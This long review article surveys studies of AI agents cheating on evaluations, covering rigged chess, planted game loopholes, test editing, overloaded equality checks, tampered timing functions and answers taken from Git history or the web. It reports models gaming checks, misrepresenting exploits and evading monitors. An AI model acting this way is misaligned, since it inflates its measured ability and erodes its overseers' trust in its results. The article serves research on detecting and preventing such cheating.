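Phan and colleagues also built their own chess and Go tests, which avoid some of these problems. The agent starts from a favourable position, so it can win honestly, and the prompt says that the tournament is meant to evaluate its playing ability. A configuration file reveals an engine that ranks moves. Grok 4.7 cheated in all its episodes, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 93 percent, GPT-6 Astra in 25 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. When the researchers added "Don't cheat!" to the chess prompt, Astra's rate was zero but Gemini's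 was still 87 percent, so the lack of an explicit rule cannot explain Gemini's cheating. However, the prompt also tells agents to look through the files before their first move, so these tests cannot show whether an agent would have looked without being told to.

### Games with planted loopholes

Earlier studies, including those by Palisade and the frontier-model evaluator METR, relied on people or language models to spot exploits in the records. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted the loopholes themselves so that a program could detect their use. They took text games such as Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship from the TextArena collection and added a mock file system, with commands for listing folders and for reading, moving and decrypting files. In two-player games, the agent could also write to files.

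All the agent's actions pass through this added layer. For each loophole, the designers define a function h(obs, a), which equals 1 if action a, taken after observation obs, uses the loophole, and 0 otherwise. A trajectory is a series of games that the agent plays while remembering the earlier ones, and the hack rate is the share of trajectories in which the agent uses a loophole at least once. For their main comparison, Roth and colleagues ran 12 models on 21 games, with five trajectories of three games for each model in each environment.

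| Planted loophole | What counts as using it | Average hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden solution | Reading a file that contains the answer | 12.7% |
| Logical bug | Exploiting a flaw in the game's source code | 34.8% |
| Opponent's prompt, readable | Reading the opponent's private instructions | 17.5% |
| Opponent's prompt, editable | Adding text to what the opponent sees each turn | 3.8% |

The rates varied widely between models. Grok 4.1 Fast read the hidden solution in 56 percent of trajectories, while the other 11 models averaged about 9 percent. GPT-5.4 never read the solution but exploited logical bugs in 28 percent of trajectories. Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited logical bugs in only 8 percent but read its opponent's instructions in 34 percent.

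Bergstrom's objection applies here too. The Wordle prompt tells the agent that it has access to the user's files and that using them does not count as a turn, and it does not forbid opening any of them. Roth and colleagues left this ambiguous on purpose, because real instructions rarely list everything an agent must not do. They acknowledge that an agent may open a file out of curiosity. In a separate experiment, they told five models to play fair and avoid hacks. Cheating rates fell for every model, but not to zero. Telling the models that they would be replaced if they lost made little difference, though the Claude and Gemini models cheated less under that kind of pressure.

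Most models used more exploits when the games were harder. Roth and colleagues cut the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two, raised the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi from three to seven, and shuffled a sliding-tile puzzle with 50 random moves instead of 5. In the Tower of Hanoi, part of the rise could be accidental. The planted bug lets a player put a large disk on a smaller one, and the shortest solution grows from 7 moves to 127, so the agent has far more chances to make an illegal move by mistake. This does not explain the rise in Wordle, where the harder version gives the agent fewer turns.

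### The wait before the first exploit

To see when exploits begin, Roth and colleagues had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with the answer to each game hidden in the file system. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 of these series. They often played several games, winning some and losing others, before they first read the answer. After that, they almost always read it again. Two other models, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5, never read the answer in this set-up.

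All these models know how to list a folder and open a file, so knowledge alone does not make an agent exploit a loophole at once. After the first exploit, these models repeated it in almost every later game, so something in the accumulated context must have made it more likely. The delay alone would not show this, because a model that read the file with a fixed probability of 0.2 in each game would also take five games on average to do it for the first time. But that model would then repeat the exploit in only about one in five later games.

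Models may repeat an exploit because it is easier the second time, which is a simpler explanation than Roth and colleagues' description of hacking as "addictive". The first exploit requires the model to look around a file system that it does not need for the game. By the next game, it has already found the answer's location and can read the answer with one or two commands. In one record, Gemini wrote that it had used a decrypted file in the previous game, and it checked whether the same approach would work again. The repetition resembles the loop in Boat Race, except that no training step reinforced it. Moving the answer after each game would help to distinguish a habit of cheating from reuse of a known file location.

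In another experiment, they varied how well the Wordle answer was hidden, from a file whose location the prompt gave away to an encrypted file deep among decoys, and ran each model 30 times at each level. The hack rate fell as the answer became harder to find. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 read the answer every time when the prompt told them where it was, but never at the next level, where they only had to list the contents of their home folder to see it. Effort may not explain the whole difference, since being told the location may have seemed like permission. Even so, a model that would not search for an answer can still use one when told where it is.

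Newer agents can also be more likely both to find a loophole and to use it. On other *CheatBench* tasks, Phan and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came across fewer of the planted clues than newer agents did, and cheated less often after finding one.

### Familiar tricks and unfamiliar bugs

To read a hidden solution, a model has to look for the file, but it already knows from prior knowledge that an answer may be on the disk and which commands could find it. The logical bugs require more exploration, because Roth and colleagues wrote a different one for each game. Their version of Wordle accepts guesses of fewer than five letters and fills the gap with letters from the secret word, so a guess of "a" brings in the last four letters of the answer. A model that knew only ordinary Wordle would not expect this. It would have to read the source code or come across the bug by entering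 a short word.

A model can find an exploit quickly by reading the code. In one game that allowed only two guesses, a model started with the source file, noticed the padding and planned to enter a single letter. It then searched for a stored answer, opened a file named answer.txt and guessed "agate". The published excerpt contains no ordinary guess before that. A model can find an unfamiliar bug almost as soon as a familiar trick if the code is short and the flaw is visible in a line or two. The flaw behind box surfing in hide-and-seek was much harder to see from the code.

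The averages of 34.8 and 12.7 percent don't show that models find bugs more easily than hidden files, because they come from different sets of games, five for the bugs and 11 for the solutions. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that models can also trigger some bugs by accident, for example by misplacing a disk. Gemma 4 31B never opened a solution file but triggered bugs in 36 percent of trajectories. When it did not use the bugs, it had the lowest success rate of the 12 models on the bug games, so mistakes may account for part of the 36 percent.

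Some records clearly show models using exploits deliberately. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the bug in the Tower of Hanoi code and wrote that it would exploit it to finish in far fewer moves. In one Wordle game, Gemini noticed the padding and decided not to use it because that would break the rules, but then investigated where the program stored the secret word. A model's willingness to use one exploit therefore doesn't reliably predict whether it will use another, even in the same game.

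### Warnings about known and unknown exploits

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the same method to 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, a widely used test of coding agents. They copied each task's reference solution and tests into an admin folder that the agent could open, and a monitoring program recorded every read or write there. Five agents attempted each task once without a warning and once with each of four warnings.

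| Agent | No warning | "Hacking vulnerability" possible | "Information leak" possible | Do not access solution or test files | Do not read admin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

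The first column probably includes some good-faith use of the folder. Roth and colleagues describe the note they placed in the folder as a sign not to explore, but the wording they print only explains what the files are for. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user it had, and offered to redo the task without them.

Among the runs with the vaguest warning in which an agent opened the planted files, half of the first exploits came in the first quarter of the run and most came in the first half. Wordle players often took several games to find their first exploit. The difference is probably partly because coding agents list folders and open files as part of honest work, so they come across the admin folder without searching for it, while a Wordle player can finish every game without opening a file.

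The vaguest warning said only that the environment might include a vulnerability and that the agent should avoid it. Roth and colleagues consider this the most realistic case, since a designer cannot name a flaw that nobody has found. The warning roughly halved the exploit rate for four of the agents. It did not help with Gemini, whose rate rose from 41 of 86 runs to 52 of 87, though the rise could be due to chance. In one of those runs, Gemini considered whether using the reference solution was an exploit and decided that it was valid problem-solving. A more specific warning, which named the kind of flaw (an information leak) but not its location, brought the other four agents below 6 percent.

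The experiment shows that a general warning partly protects against an unnamed exploit. It doesn't show whether banning a known exploit also deters others, because no condition warned about one exploit and planted a different one. One case in the records hints that it may not. When told not to read the contents of admin, GLM-5.2 ran the solution and test scripts instead, reasoning that the instruction prohibited only reading them.

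Naming the folder in the ban also worked no better for Gemini than describing the forbidden files. Gemini opened the planted files in 14 of 86 runs when the ban named the folder and in 6 of 86 when it described the files. This difference could also be due to chance, although naming the folder tells an agent where to look.

The monitoring covers only the admin folder. If an agent obeyed the ban but passed the tests some other way without doing the task, the program would record the run as honest. The zeros in the last two columns show that GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 left the planted files alone, but they could have used other exploits.

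## Software and AI research tasks: exploits by frontier models under evaluation

Evaluators give models programming and research tasks to estimate how much useful work the models can do. An agent has to write and run code for these tasks, which also lets it alter tests, look for stored answers or mislead the scoring program. If nobody notices, the model looks more capable than it is.

### Altered clocks and stored answers

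METR takes its tasks from three collections. HCAST has 189 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, AI research and general reasoning. RE-Bench has harder AI research problems that require experiments and efficient use of computing power. SWAA has short software tasks, which help measure older models. METR used 170 tasks from these collections to evaluate GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model.

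In January 2025, METR observed models changing tests or scoring code and obtaining the answers used to check their work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, quotes this observation in the *Background* to its own study of cheating.

According to *ImpossibleBench*, METR reported later that year that OpenAI's o3 had replaced the time function in an RE-Bench evaluation to trick the scoring program. This exploit mostly requires ordinary Python knowledge. A program usually times code by reading a clock before and after it runs and taking the difference. Python lets running code replace one function with another, and the replacement also affects the scoring program if both run in the same process. A model can learn all of this from public code but, as with the file that stored the chess position, it still has to find out whether the trick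 works on a particular scorer.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer to one of METR's tasks. This requires knowing that an automatic scorer must contain the right answer or a way to compute it, and how to recover hidden code. In Thaman's log-file task, o3 only had to list a folder to find the precomputed answers. On another METR task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. This resembles exploration because the model ran an experiment to learn about the tests, but it needed prior knowledge to design the experiment.

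METR runs a language-model monitor over its evaluation records to find exploits. When a model has unambiguously cheated and appears to have succeeded, staff re-score the attempt as a failure. Monitors can make mistakes, so METR (2025) built MALT, a set of hand-reviewed transcripts for testing them. It includes exploits that arose naturally, others that researchers prompted, and ordinary runs for comparison.

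### The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR fits a curve that can be written as p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where p(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

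How METR counted exploits made little difference to its estimate of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon, which was 2 hours 42 minutes when exploits counted as failures and 3 hours 50 minutes when they counted as successes. In June 2026, METR (2026) got very different results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software.

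| How METR counts detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The formula shows how a limited number of exploits could have such a large effect. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a 50 percent chance of completing a 162-minute task and an 80 percent chance of completing one of about 30 minutes, which implies that b is about 0.82. With that value, a model that completes 40 percent of 20-hour tasks has a horizon of about 12 hours, and one that completes 90 percent has a horizon of about 290 hours. Relabeling half of the 20-hour runs therefore multiplies the horizon by 24. The 40 and 90 percent rates are invented, but the resulting ratio is close to the gap that METR found.

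None of the three methods shows what the model could have done without cheating. Counting an exploit as a failure is too harsh if the model could have solved the task legitimately, while counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

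OpenAI attributes the model's behaviour to overeagerness and to reading instructions too permissively, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. When OpenAI replayed real coding tasks from its own employees, the model did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one task in 400. That category also covers behaviour other than exploits, such as uploading sensitive data to unapproved services, so the figure does not measure how often the model games ordinary work.

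### Successful and unsuccessful exploits at CAISI

In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI published the results of a search through the centre's old evaluation records. They count an exploit as cheating if it undermines what the test is meant to measure, even if the model broke no stated rule. For example, a model might find the solution in a place it wasn't meant to have access to, or satisfy the scoring program without doing the task.

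Successful cheating was rare on most benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified asks agents to fix real bugs. Agents succeeded by looking up newer code in 0.1 percent of its records and by gaming the tests in 0.2 percent. The rate of successful cheating was 0.3 percent on Cybench, where agents solve security puzzles to find a secret string called a flag. It reached 4.8 percent on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, where agents have to use a particular known vulnerability to produce some effect on a server. The scoring program checked only for the effect, so models could pass by overwhelming the server with data.

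Several models exploited the same few CVE-Bench tasks. One was GPT-4o, which predates OpenAI's reasoning models, so a model doesn't need reasoning training to find a simple exploit. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found that only one of five models, OpenAI's o4-mini, successfully gamed the tests, which it did on 5 of 498 tasks. In one task, it was supposed to fix a bug that made an internal check fail, but it disabled the check instead.

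Unsuccessful attempts were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models in CAISI's Cybench comparison tried to guess a flag at least once, and none succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, all five models edited test files on at least one task. Editing a failing test works in many programming environments, but it could not work here because the benchmark restores those files before scoring. The models had some propensity to use the exploit, but their exposure was zero because it never earned a reward.

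CAISI used several language models to review each transcript and score their confidence, from 1 to 10, that it contained cheating. CAISI reports cases with an average confidence of at least 5, and people confirmed the successful ones. The reviewers could have missed some cheating, so the published rates are lower bounds.

CAISI acknowledges in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that its Cybench prompt did not forbid agents from looking up flags online, and that its CVE-Bench prompt did not require them to use the specified vulnerability. It has since added both rules. CAISI also recommends checking that agents follow such rules, because otherwise a model that ignores them can outscore one that follows them.

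### Tests that contradict the specification

Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built *ImpossibleBench*, a set of coding tasks that no honest solution could pass, which removed much of the doubt about what counts as an exploit. They changed the tests of two coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification, much as Ozer and Nti later did on a smaller scale. The researchers told the agent to follow the specification, to stop if it found a faulty test, and not to modify the tests, so they count every pass as cheating.

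ImpossibleBench changes the tests for coding tasks in two ways. The one-off version alters the expected result of a single test, so that, for example, a function whose correct output is 4 must return 5. The conflicting version keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different expected result, so the same call must return both 4 and 5. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the changes. For the tasks based on SWE-bench, ImpossibleBench leaves out any that the original fix or an empty submission could still pass.

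GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, which involve large repositories with many files, but on only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, which require writing a single function. The two tests also used different agent software, and the SWE-bench version had more tools, so codebase size may not account for the whole difference.

The models used four techniques:

| Technique | How it passes the test | What the model has to know |
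|---|---|---|
| Editing the tests | Changes the expected result to match the code | Where the tests are and how they state a result |
| Overloading comparison | Returns an object that counts as equal to different values | That Python lets programmers redefine equality |
| Recording extra state | Counts calls to a function and changes its answer | That a program can remember earlier calls |
| Special-casing | Recognises the test and returns what it expects | Which inputs or conditions the test uses |

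In one conflicting task, a test for the web framework Django required a value to equal two different strings. GPT-5 wrote a class that counted as equal to any string, and explained in a comment that this would satisfy tests "expecting flexible equality". The solution is less inventive than it looks, because redefining equality is a standard feature of Python and the test contained everything GPT-5 needed to know about this particular task.

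The results a test expects also limit which techniques can work. If only one expected result is wrong, the agent can write a special case for that input. If the same input must give two answers, an ordinary special case fails, and the agent has to edit the tests, keep count of calls or change how comparison works. OpenAI's models followed this pattern, mostly using special cases on the one-off SWE-bench tasks but all four techniques on the conflicting ones. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mainly edited the tests in both versions. Predicting which technique an agent would choose therefore required knowing the model as well as the tests.

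Claude Sonnet 3.7 correctly fixed a bug in the machine-learning library scikit-learn, but a faulty test failed. The model worked out that the test made no sense and ran a separate script to confirm this. Its instructions were to stop at that point, but it reversed the test's condition instead and said so in its final summary.

In a less clear case, Claude Opus 4.1 had to make Django prefer a new setting name over an old one. It first did this correctly, but when its code failed the altered test, it reversed the order and justified the change as backward compatibility. The researchers could not tell whether it had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. Claude Opus 4, which they were using as a monitor, accepted the explanation. Monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench tasks.

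Exploits are much less common when an honest solution can pass. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave three coding agents difficult LiveCodeBench problems along with files containing the tests, which the agents could read and edit. On 145 problems with sound tests, GPT-5 hard-coded answers in 0.7 percent of cases, Claude Sonnet 4 in 2.1 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro in none. On nine problems whose tests rejected valid answers or broke the problem's rules, they hard-coded answers in four, three and two cases respectively. Nine problems are too few to rank the models, but all three could hard-code answers and rarely did so when the tests were sound, even though many of their honest attempts failed.

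### Instructions, access and a way to stop

The low rate on the LiveCodeBench version of *ImpossibleBench* depended on the wording of the prompt. In all four prompts they compared, the researchers told the model not to modify the tests. In the loosest prompt, they also asked it to pass every test, which could be read as permission to use some other trick. Removing that request made little difference, and GPT-5 and o3 still cheated on more than 85 percent of the conflicting tasks. In the strictest prompt, they told the model to stop and report a faulty test rather than fit its code to it. This cut GPT-5's rate from 92 percent to 1 percent, but o3 still cheated on 33 percent of the tasks.

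GPT-5 therefore had the knowledge and ability to cheat on nearly all of these simple tasks, and a clear instruction was enough to stop it. Such an instruction worked less well on SWE-bench, where GPT-5 cheated on 54 percent of the conflicting tasks with a strict prompt and 66 percent with a looser one. In a large repository, a model may find it harder to see that a test is wrong, and so not realize that the instruction about faulty tests applies.

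Letting agents end a task by submitting a phrase that asks for human help was more effective. GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54 percent to 9 percent, and o3's fell from 49 percent to 12 percent. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. The option slightly reduced performance on the original, solvable tasks.

The researchers also varied access to the tests. Hiding them brought successful cheating close to zero but also made honest work harder. Read-only access restored honest performance and stopped agents from editing the tests, which particularly affected Opus 4.1. Agents could still use special-casing or overloaded comparisons, which only require seeing the tests. General knowledge of testing is therefore of limited use for these exploits unless the agent can see what a particular test expects.

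Repeated feedback from the scoring program mattered less. Across all models, the cheating rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks was 33 percent when agents could submit once and 38 percent when they could submit several times and see which tests had failed. Most exploits therefore did not depend on trial and error against the scorer, although an agent with the right tools could run the tests itself before submitting.

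### What models say about their exploits

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models about their conduct after cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its explicit rules to reach the goal. Models did not consistently acknowledge attempts to cheat, and described them as wrong less than half the time. They often said the action was allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes reflect a real misunderstanding.

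The models' written reasoning was also an unreliable sign of cheating. It often did not mention the cheating, and in some cases it addressed whether an action would be cheating before the model took that action anyway. In Thaman's benchmark, 72 percent of exploits by models with visible reasoning came with an explicit rationale, and the models tended to present exploits as sensible ways to save effort. One model wrote that changing the number of iterations in a speed test would improve the reported result and be "simpler and more reliable than rewriting the algorithm".

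Every model AISI tested attempted to cheat at least some of the time. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol stood out in METR's evaluation but not in AISI's, so a model's rank on one set of tasks may not carry over to another. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and attempts to cheat, and it suggests that training methods have a large effect.

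Some attempts involve systems outside the test itself. In a 2024 test, OpenAI's o1 used a misconfigured host to complete a broken challenge. AISI describes a more recent case in which a model given an accidentally impossible task tried to access the institute's evaluation infrastructure.

### Two models with the same pretraining

Knowledge from pretraining text and code does not seem to be enough to explain how often models exploit loopholes. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models that share their architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek-V3 then learned mainly from example answers (supervised fine-tuning), while R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. On the same tasks, V3 used exploits 0.6 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6 percent), and R1-Zero used them 13.9 percent of the time (10.0 to 18.5 percent).

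The gap between V3 and R1-Zero is good evidence that training after pretraining affects the use of exploits. It does not show that reward caused the gap, because R1-Zero also lacked the fine-tuning that V3 received. The examples in that fine-tuning may have taught V3 to follow instructions and do each step, and R1-Zero may have cheated more because it lacked this training. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to reason for longer, which could have helped R1-Zero notice loopholes that V3 overlooked. In that case, some of the gap would reflect ability to find exploits rather than willingness to use them. However, R1-Zero was not much more capable overall, since it completed 81.2 percent of the tasks and V3 completed 77.8 percent.

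A clearer test would take two copies of one fine-tuned model, give only one of them further reinforcement learning, and tell both where the loophole is. Any remaining difference in how often they exploit it would come from disposition.

Thaman also compares models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and in each case the models that relied most on reinforcement learning for reasoning had higher exploit rates. GPT-4o used exploits 0.9 percent of the time and o3 11.8 percent. These comparisons have more confounders, since the models also differ in age, pretraining and ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are exceptions. Thaman describes reinforcement learning as one component of their training, yet they completed 86.2 and 88.5 percent of tasks with no recorded exploits. Training with rewards evidently does not have to produce a high exploit rate, and a capable model can avoid using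 common exploit techniques that it must know.

The exploit rates for individual task families look more precise than the samples allow. Thaman tested each model on ten instances in each of four families. Even if each instance counts as six separate steps, a single exploit would give a rate of 1.7 percent for the family, yet the rates for V3 are between 0.4 and 0.8 percent. The overall gap between V3 and R1-Zero is too large for this discrepancy to reverse.

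Thaman then made the tasks harder without changing the loopholes, by adding data and hidden checks and tightening the limits on time and memory. Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls, up from 12. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models. V3 went from 0.6 to 3.9 percent, R1-Zero from 13.9 to 22.3 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from zero to 1.8 percent, though the last increase could be due to chance. The models knew no more than before, but solving the tasks honestly now took more work compared with the shortcut. Gui's coding models likewise searched for existing fixes mostly on the hardest problems.

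Exploit rates also rose sharply when Thaman linked five tasks in a row. The agent could check its own work on the first four steps but not on the fifth, because the scoring program used hidden data or limits. Thaman suggests that models are more likely to take shortcuts when they cannot check whether their honest work is good enough.

Changing the environment reduced exploits without further training. Thaman restricted access to files, protected the scoring code, varied intermediate results and checked each step. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while task success barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. So the models had evidently been using exploits on some tasks they could solve without them.

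## SWE-bench and other benchmarks: finding the leaks and closing them

Thaman could harden the environment because one researcher controlled the whole benchmark. Public benchmarks are harder to repair because many groups run their own copies and build new benchmarks on the same pattern. A loophole can stay open in one place long after it is closed in another. This happened with SWE-bench, whose tasks came with the answers still on disk.

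### How the fix stayed in the repository

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real bugs. Its creators released it in 2023 and took each problem from an issue, a public report on the code-hosting site GitHub, that developers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects, as OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains. The agent gets the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write a fix of its own. The benchmark then runs the project's tests. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 problems, mostly simple bug fixes in well-known projects, according to Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*

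Each problem has its own Docker container, an isolated Linux system with the project already installed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says that nearly identical build files produce these containers in three stages, and that shared scripts carry out most of the build steps. A mistake in how the scripts handle repositories can therefore affect hundreds of problems.

Gui describes this kind of leak. The builders reset each repository to its state before the fix but left later snapshots, called commits, in storage. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) point out in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that, without a clean-up, these include every commit up to the day the repository was copied. An agent can find the fix by listing the commits from all branches and tags, which are names that point to particular commits.

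In 2025, users of SWE-bench Verified noticed agents finding fixes in later commits that had been left in the containers. In one record, Claude Sonnet 4 was working on a bug in the testing tool pytest when it found that a later version had fixed the bug and decided to apply the same fix. Members of the SWE-bench team replied that the leak had affected a tiny fraction of runs by a tiny fraction of agents, but they had made only a quick preliminary search and had no automatic way to check old records. They then released new containers without the later commits and began building a website where anyone could browse the records.

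Later figures vary widely between models. Agents in CAISI's records hardly ever succeeded this way, but the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 got about a quarter of its correct answers from the Git history, according to *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its developers claimed a score of 81.4 percent on SWE-bench. A quarter of that is about 20 points, so its score without the leak could have been as low as 61 percent. It would probably have been higher, since the model might have solved some of those problems without the history.

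Daniel Vaughan's *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), a blog post about experiments by Zheng and colleagues, describes models that went to the commit containing the fix after barely exploring the code. Gui's models typically made an honest attempt at the task first.

### Why nobody had closed it

Any competent programmer could have predicted this loophole. An ordinary Git copy includes the project's whole history, and programmers rely on this to visit an old version and return to the newest one without losing anything. The SWE-bench team had anticipated the problem. They said that before the exploit appeared, they already had code to hide later history and believed it was sufficient.

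The team's first patch was therefore faulty, and several things kept people from noticing. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* says that professional developers reviewed the problems in 2024, checking whether the tests were appropriate in scope and the issues well specified. A problem can pass both checks even if its answer is in the container. The SWE-bench team also read many records of agents at work, but these could not reveal the leak until an agent used it, and the team said that only recent models had begun to do so, perhaps because of their post-training.

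Deleting all the Git data would have been simpler, but developers read old commits to learn when a bug appeared or why someone wrote a line. The builders therefore had to keep the history up to each task's starting commit and remove everything later, which is easier to get wrong than deleting it all.

In 2025, someone publicly reported the leak in SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark from Scale AI, but Adams and colleagues still found it there in May 2026. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified because those scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

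Adams and colleagues found the same leak in Multi-SWE-bench. SWE-PolyBench's published containers did not have the leak, but its code for building new ones allowed it. SWE-bench Multilingual removed the other branches but kept tags, which could still lead to a fix.

### Other copies of the answer

Cleaning the history does not help if another copy of the answer is elsewhere on the disk. In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found several such copies while training 27-billion-parameter Qwen models on a mixture of coding, terminal and office tasks. In CodeWorld, one of their environments, the agent must add features to an existing project from a written specification, and it earns reward only if all the required tests pass. FeatureBench is a similar public benchmark.

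| Where the answer remained | Why it was there | Where agents used it |
|---|---|---|
| Git history | The repository kept commits made after the task's starting point | SWE-bench Verified |
| Build artefacts | Building a package copies the source code into another folder | CodeWorld |
| Installed copies | Package archives and caches also hold the project's code | CodeWorld and FeatureBench |
| Parallel source directories | The project had a second copy of its source files | FeatureBench |

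In one early training run, agents used an existing implementation in 12.33 percent of all CodeWorld attempts and 42.84 percent of the rewarded ones. Attempts that used one were therefore about 5.3 times as likely to earn reward as those that did not (42.84/12.33 ÷ 57.16/87.67).

Their training method would strengthen such behaviour. It compares each attempt's reward with the average of the other attempts at the same task, normally in groups of eight. If one attempt copies the answer and seven fail, the copy's advantage is 1 − 0 = 1, and each failure's is 0 − 1/7, or about −0.14. If that attempt had failed too, all eight advantages would be zero, and the rewards would provide no training signal. This is a serious problem in CodeWorld. A model that Zhang and colleagues used to screen the tasks failed all eight attempts on about 83 percent of them, and a leaked answer may be the only source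 of reward on such tasks.

Task sampling could add to the effect. The finished system draws about 60 percent of its samples from tasks the model has solved at least once, favoring those it solves about a quarter of the time. If a model solves a hard task by copying, the system will probably sample that task more often.

Zhang and colleagues removed all the leaks they had identified. They also isolated the protected test files and restored them before scoring, so an agent could not pass by editing the tests. They do not report how often agents searched for answers afterwards, so their results show that they closed particular routes but not that the agents stopped searching.

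### From Git history to the open web

Poolside, a company that develops coding models, patched its Git leak and then found agents looking for solutions elsewhere. Adams and colleagues at the company discovered one Monday that a training run of their Laguna M.1 model had gained 20 percent on SWE-Bench Pro over the weekend. Its score of about 64 percent would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. The team suspected an exploit because scores on other benchmarks had not jumped in the same way. They print a record in which the agent searches all the Git branches for a term from the task, picks a promising commit and displays the complete fix.

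After the team removed the extra history, agents looked for the project on GitHub. The team explored blocking the site, but the software that sets up the agent and scores its work needed GitHub to install other packages. Agents also have legitimate reasons to read the source code of libraries a project uses. The block was still effective for the SWE-bench family.

Agents then tried package registries, web archives and Bitbucket, another code-hosting site. The two printed examples, one with GitHub and one with a package registry, both end in error codes, so they are better evidence of what the agents tend to try than of inflated scores.

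Agents from other companies also searched the web for answers. On a Terminal-Bench task to extract moves from a video of the text game Zork I, GPT-5.4 searched a speedrunning site for the solution. Superconductor, a company that runs its own coding benchmark, found 12 runs in which agents searched GitHub for the original fix, ten by Grok 4.5 and two by Composer 2.5. According to NIST, Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers, and their performance fell by about 15 percent when Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosted many of the benchmarks.

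Cursor, which makes a code editor, audited Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-Bench Pro. The model found the fix on the public web in 57 percent of its attempts and in the Git history in 9 percent. According to GMagazine's summary of the audit, 63 percent of the successful solutions used a retrieved fix, and blocking access to the Git history and the internet lowered the score from 87.1 to 73.0 percent.

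Judging by those three numbers, the model could probably have solved most of these problems without looking up the answer. If 63 percent of its successes used a retrieved fix, it retrieved fixes for about 55 percent of all problems and solved about 32 percent without retrieving one. Its sealed score was 73 percent. Assuming it solved the same 32 percent again and none of the problems it had previously failed, the remaining 41 percent were problems whose fixes it had retrieved before, or roughly three-quarters of the 55 percent. The fall in score therefore greatly understates how often the model used the exploit.

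Some searches are hard to classify as cheating. One Terminal-Bench task required an agent to reproduce a path tracer, a program that simulates light to draw an image. The agent found smallpt, a well-known path tracer, on its author's website. The task was inspired by smallpt but did not copy it directly. Adams and colleagues decline to call the search outright cheating, because relating a new problem to a solved one is an important engineering skill.

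They added a warning to the prompt, which reduced the exploits but did not eliminate them, and they are developing language-model judges to flag known kinds of exploit. They conclude that benchmark design alone cannot solve the problem, because an agent with network access will always be able to find some reference solution. This argument is convincing when the bugs are public and the agent has network access, but many tasks can run offline. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes containers with no network access and no Git history from after the original issue. New tasks with unpublished solutions would also help.

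Both remedies have drawbacks. An offline test does not measure how well an agent uses online documentation, and sealing the container cannot remove a fix that the model memorised in pretraining. Relying on new tasks means someone has to keep writing them.

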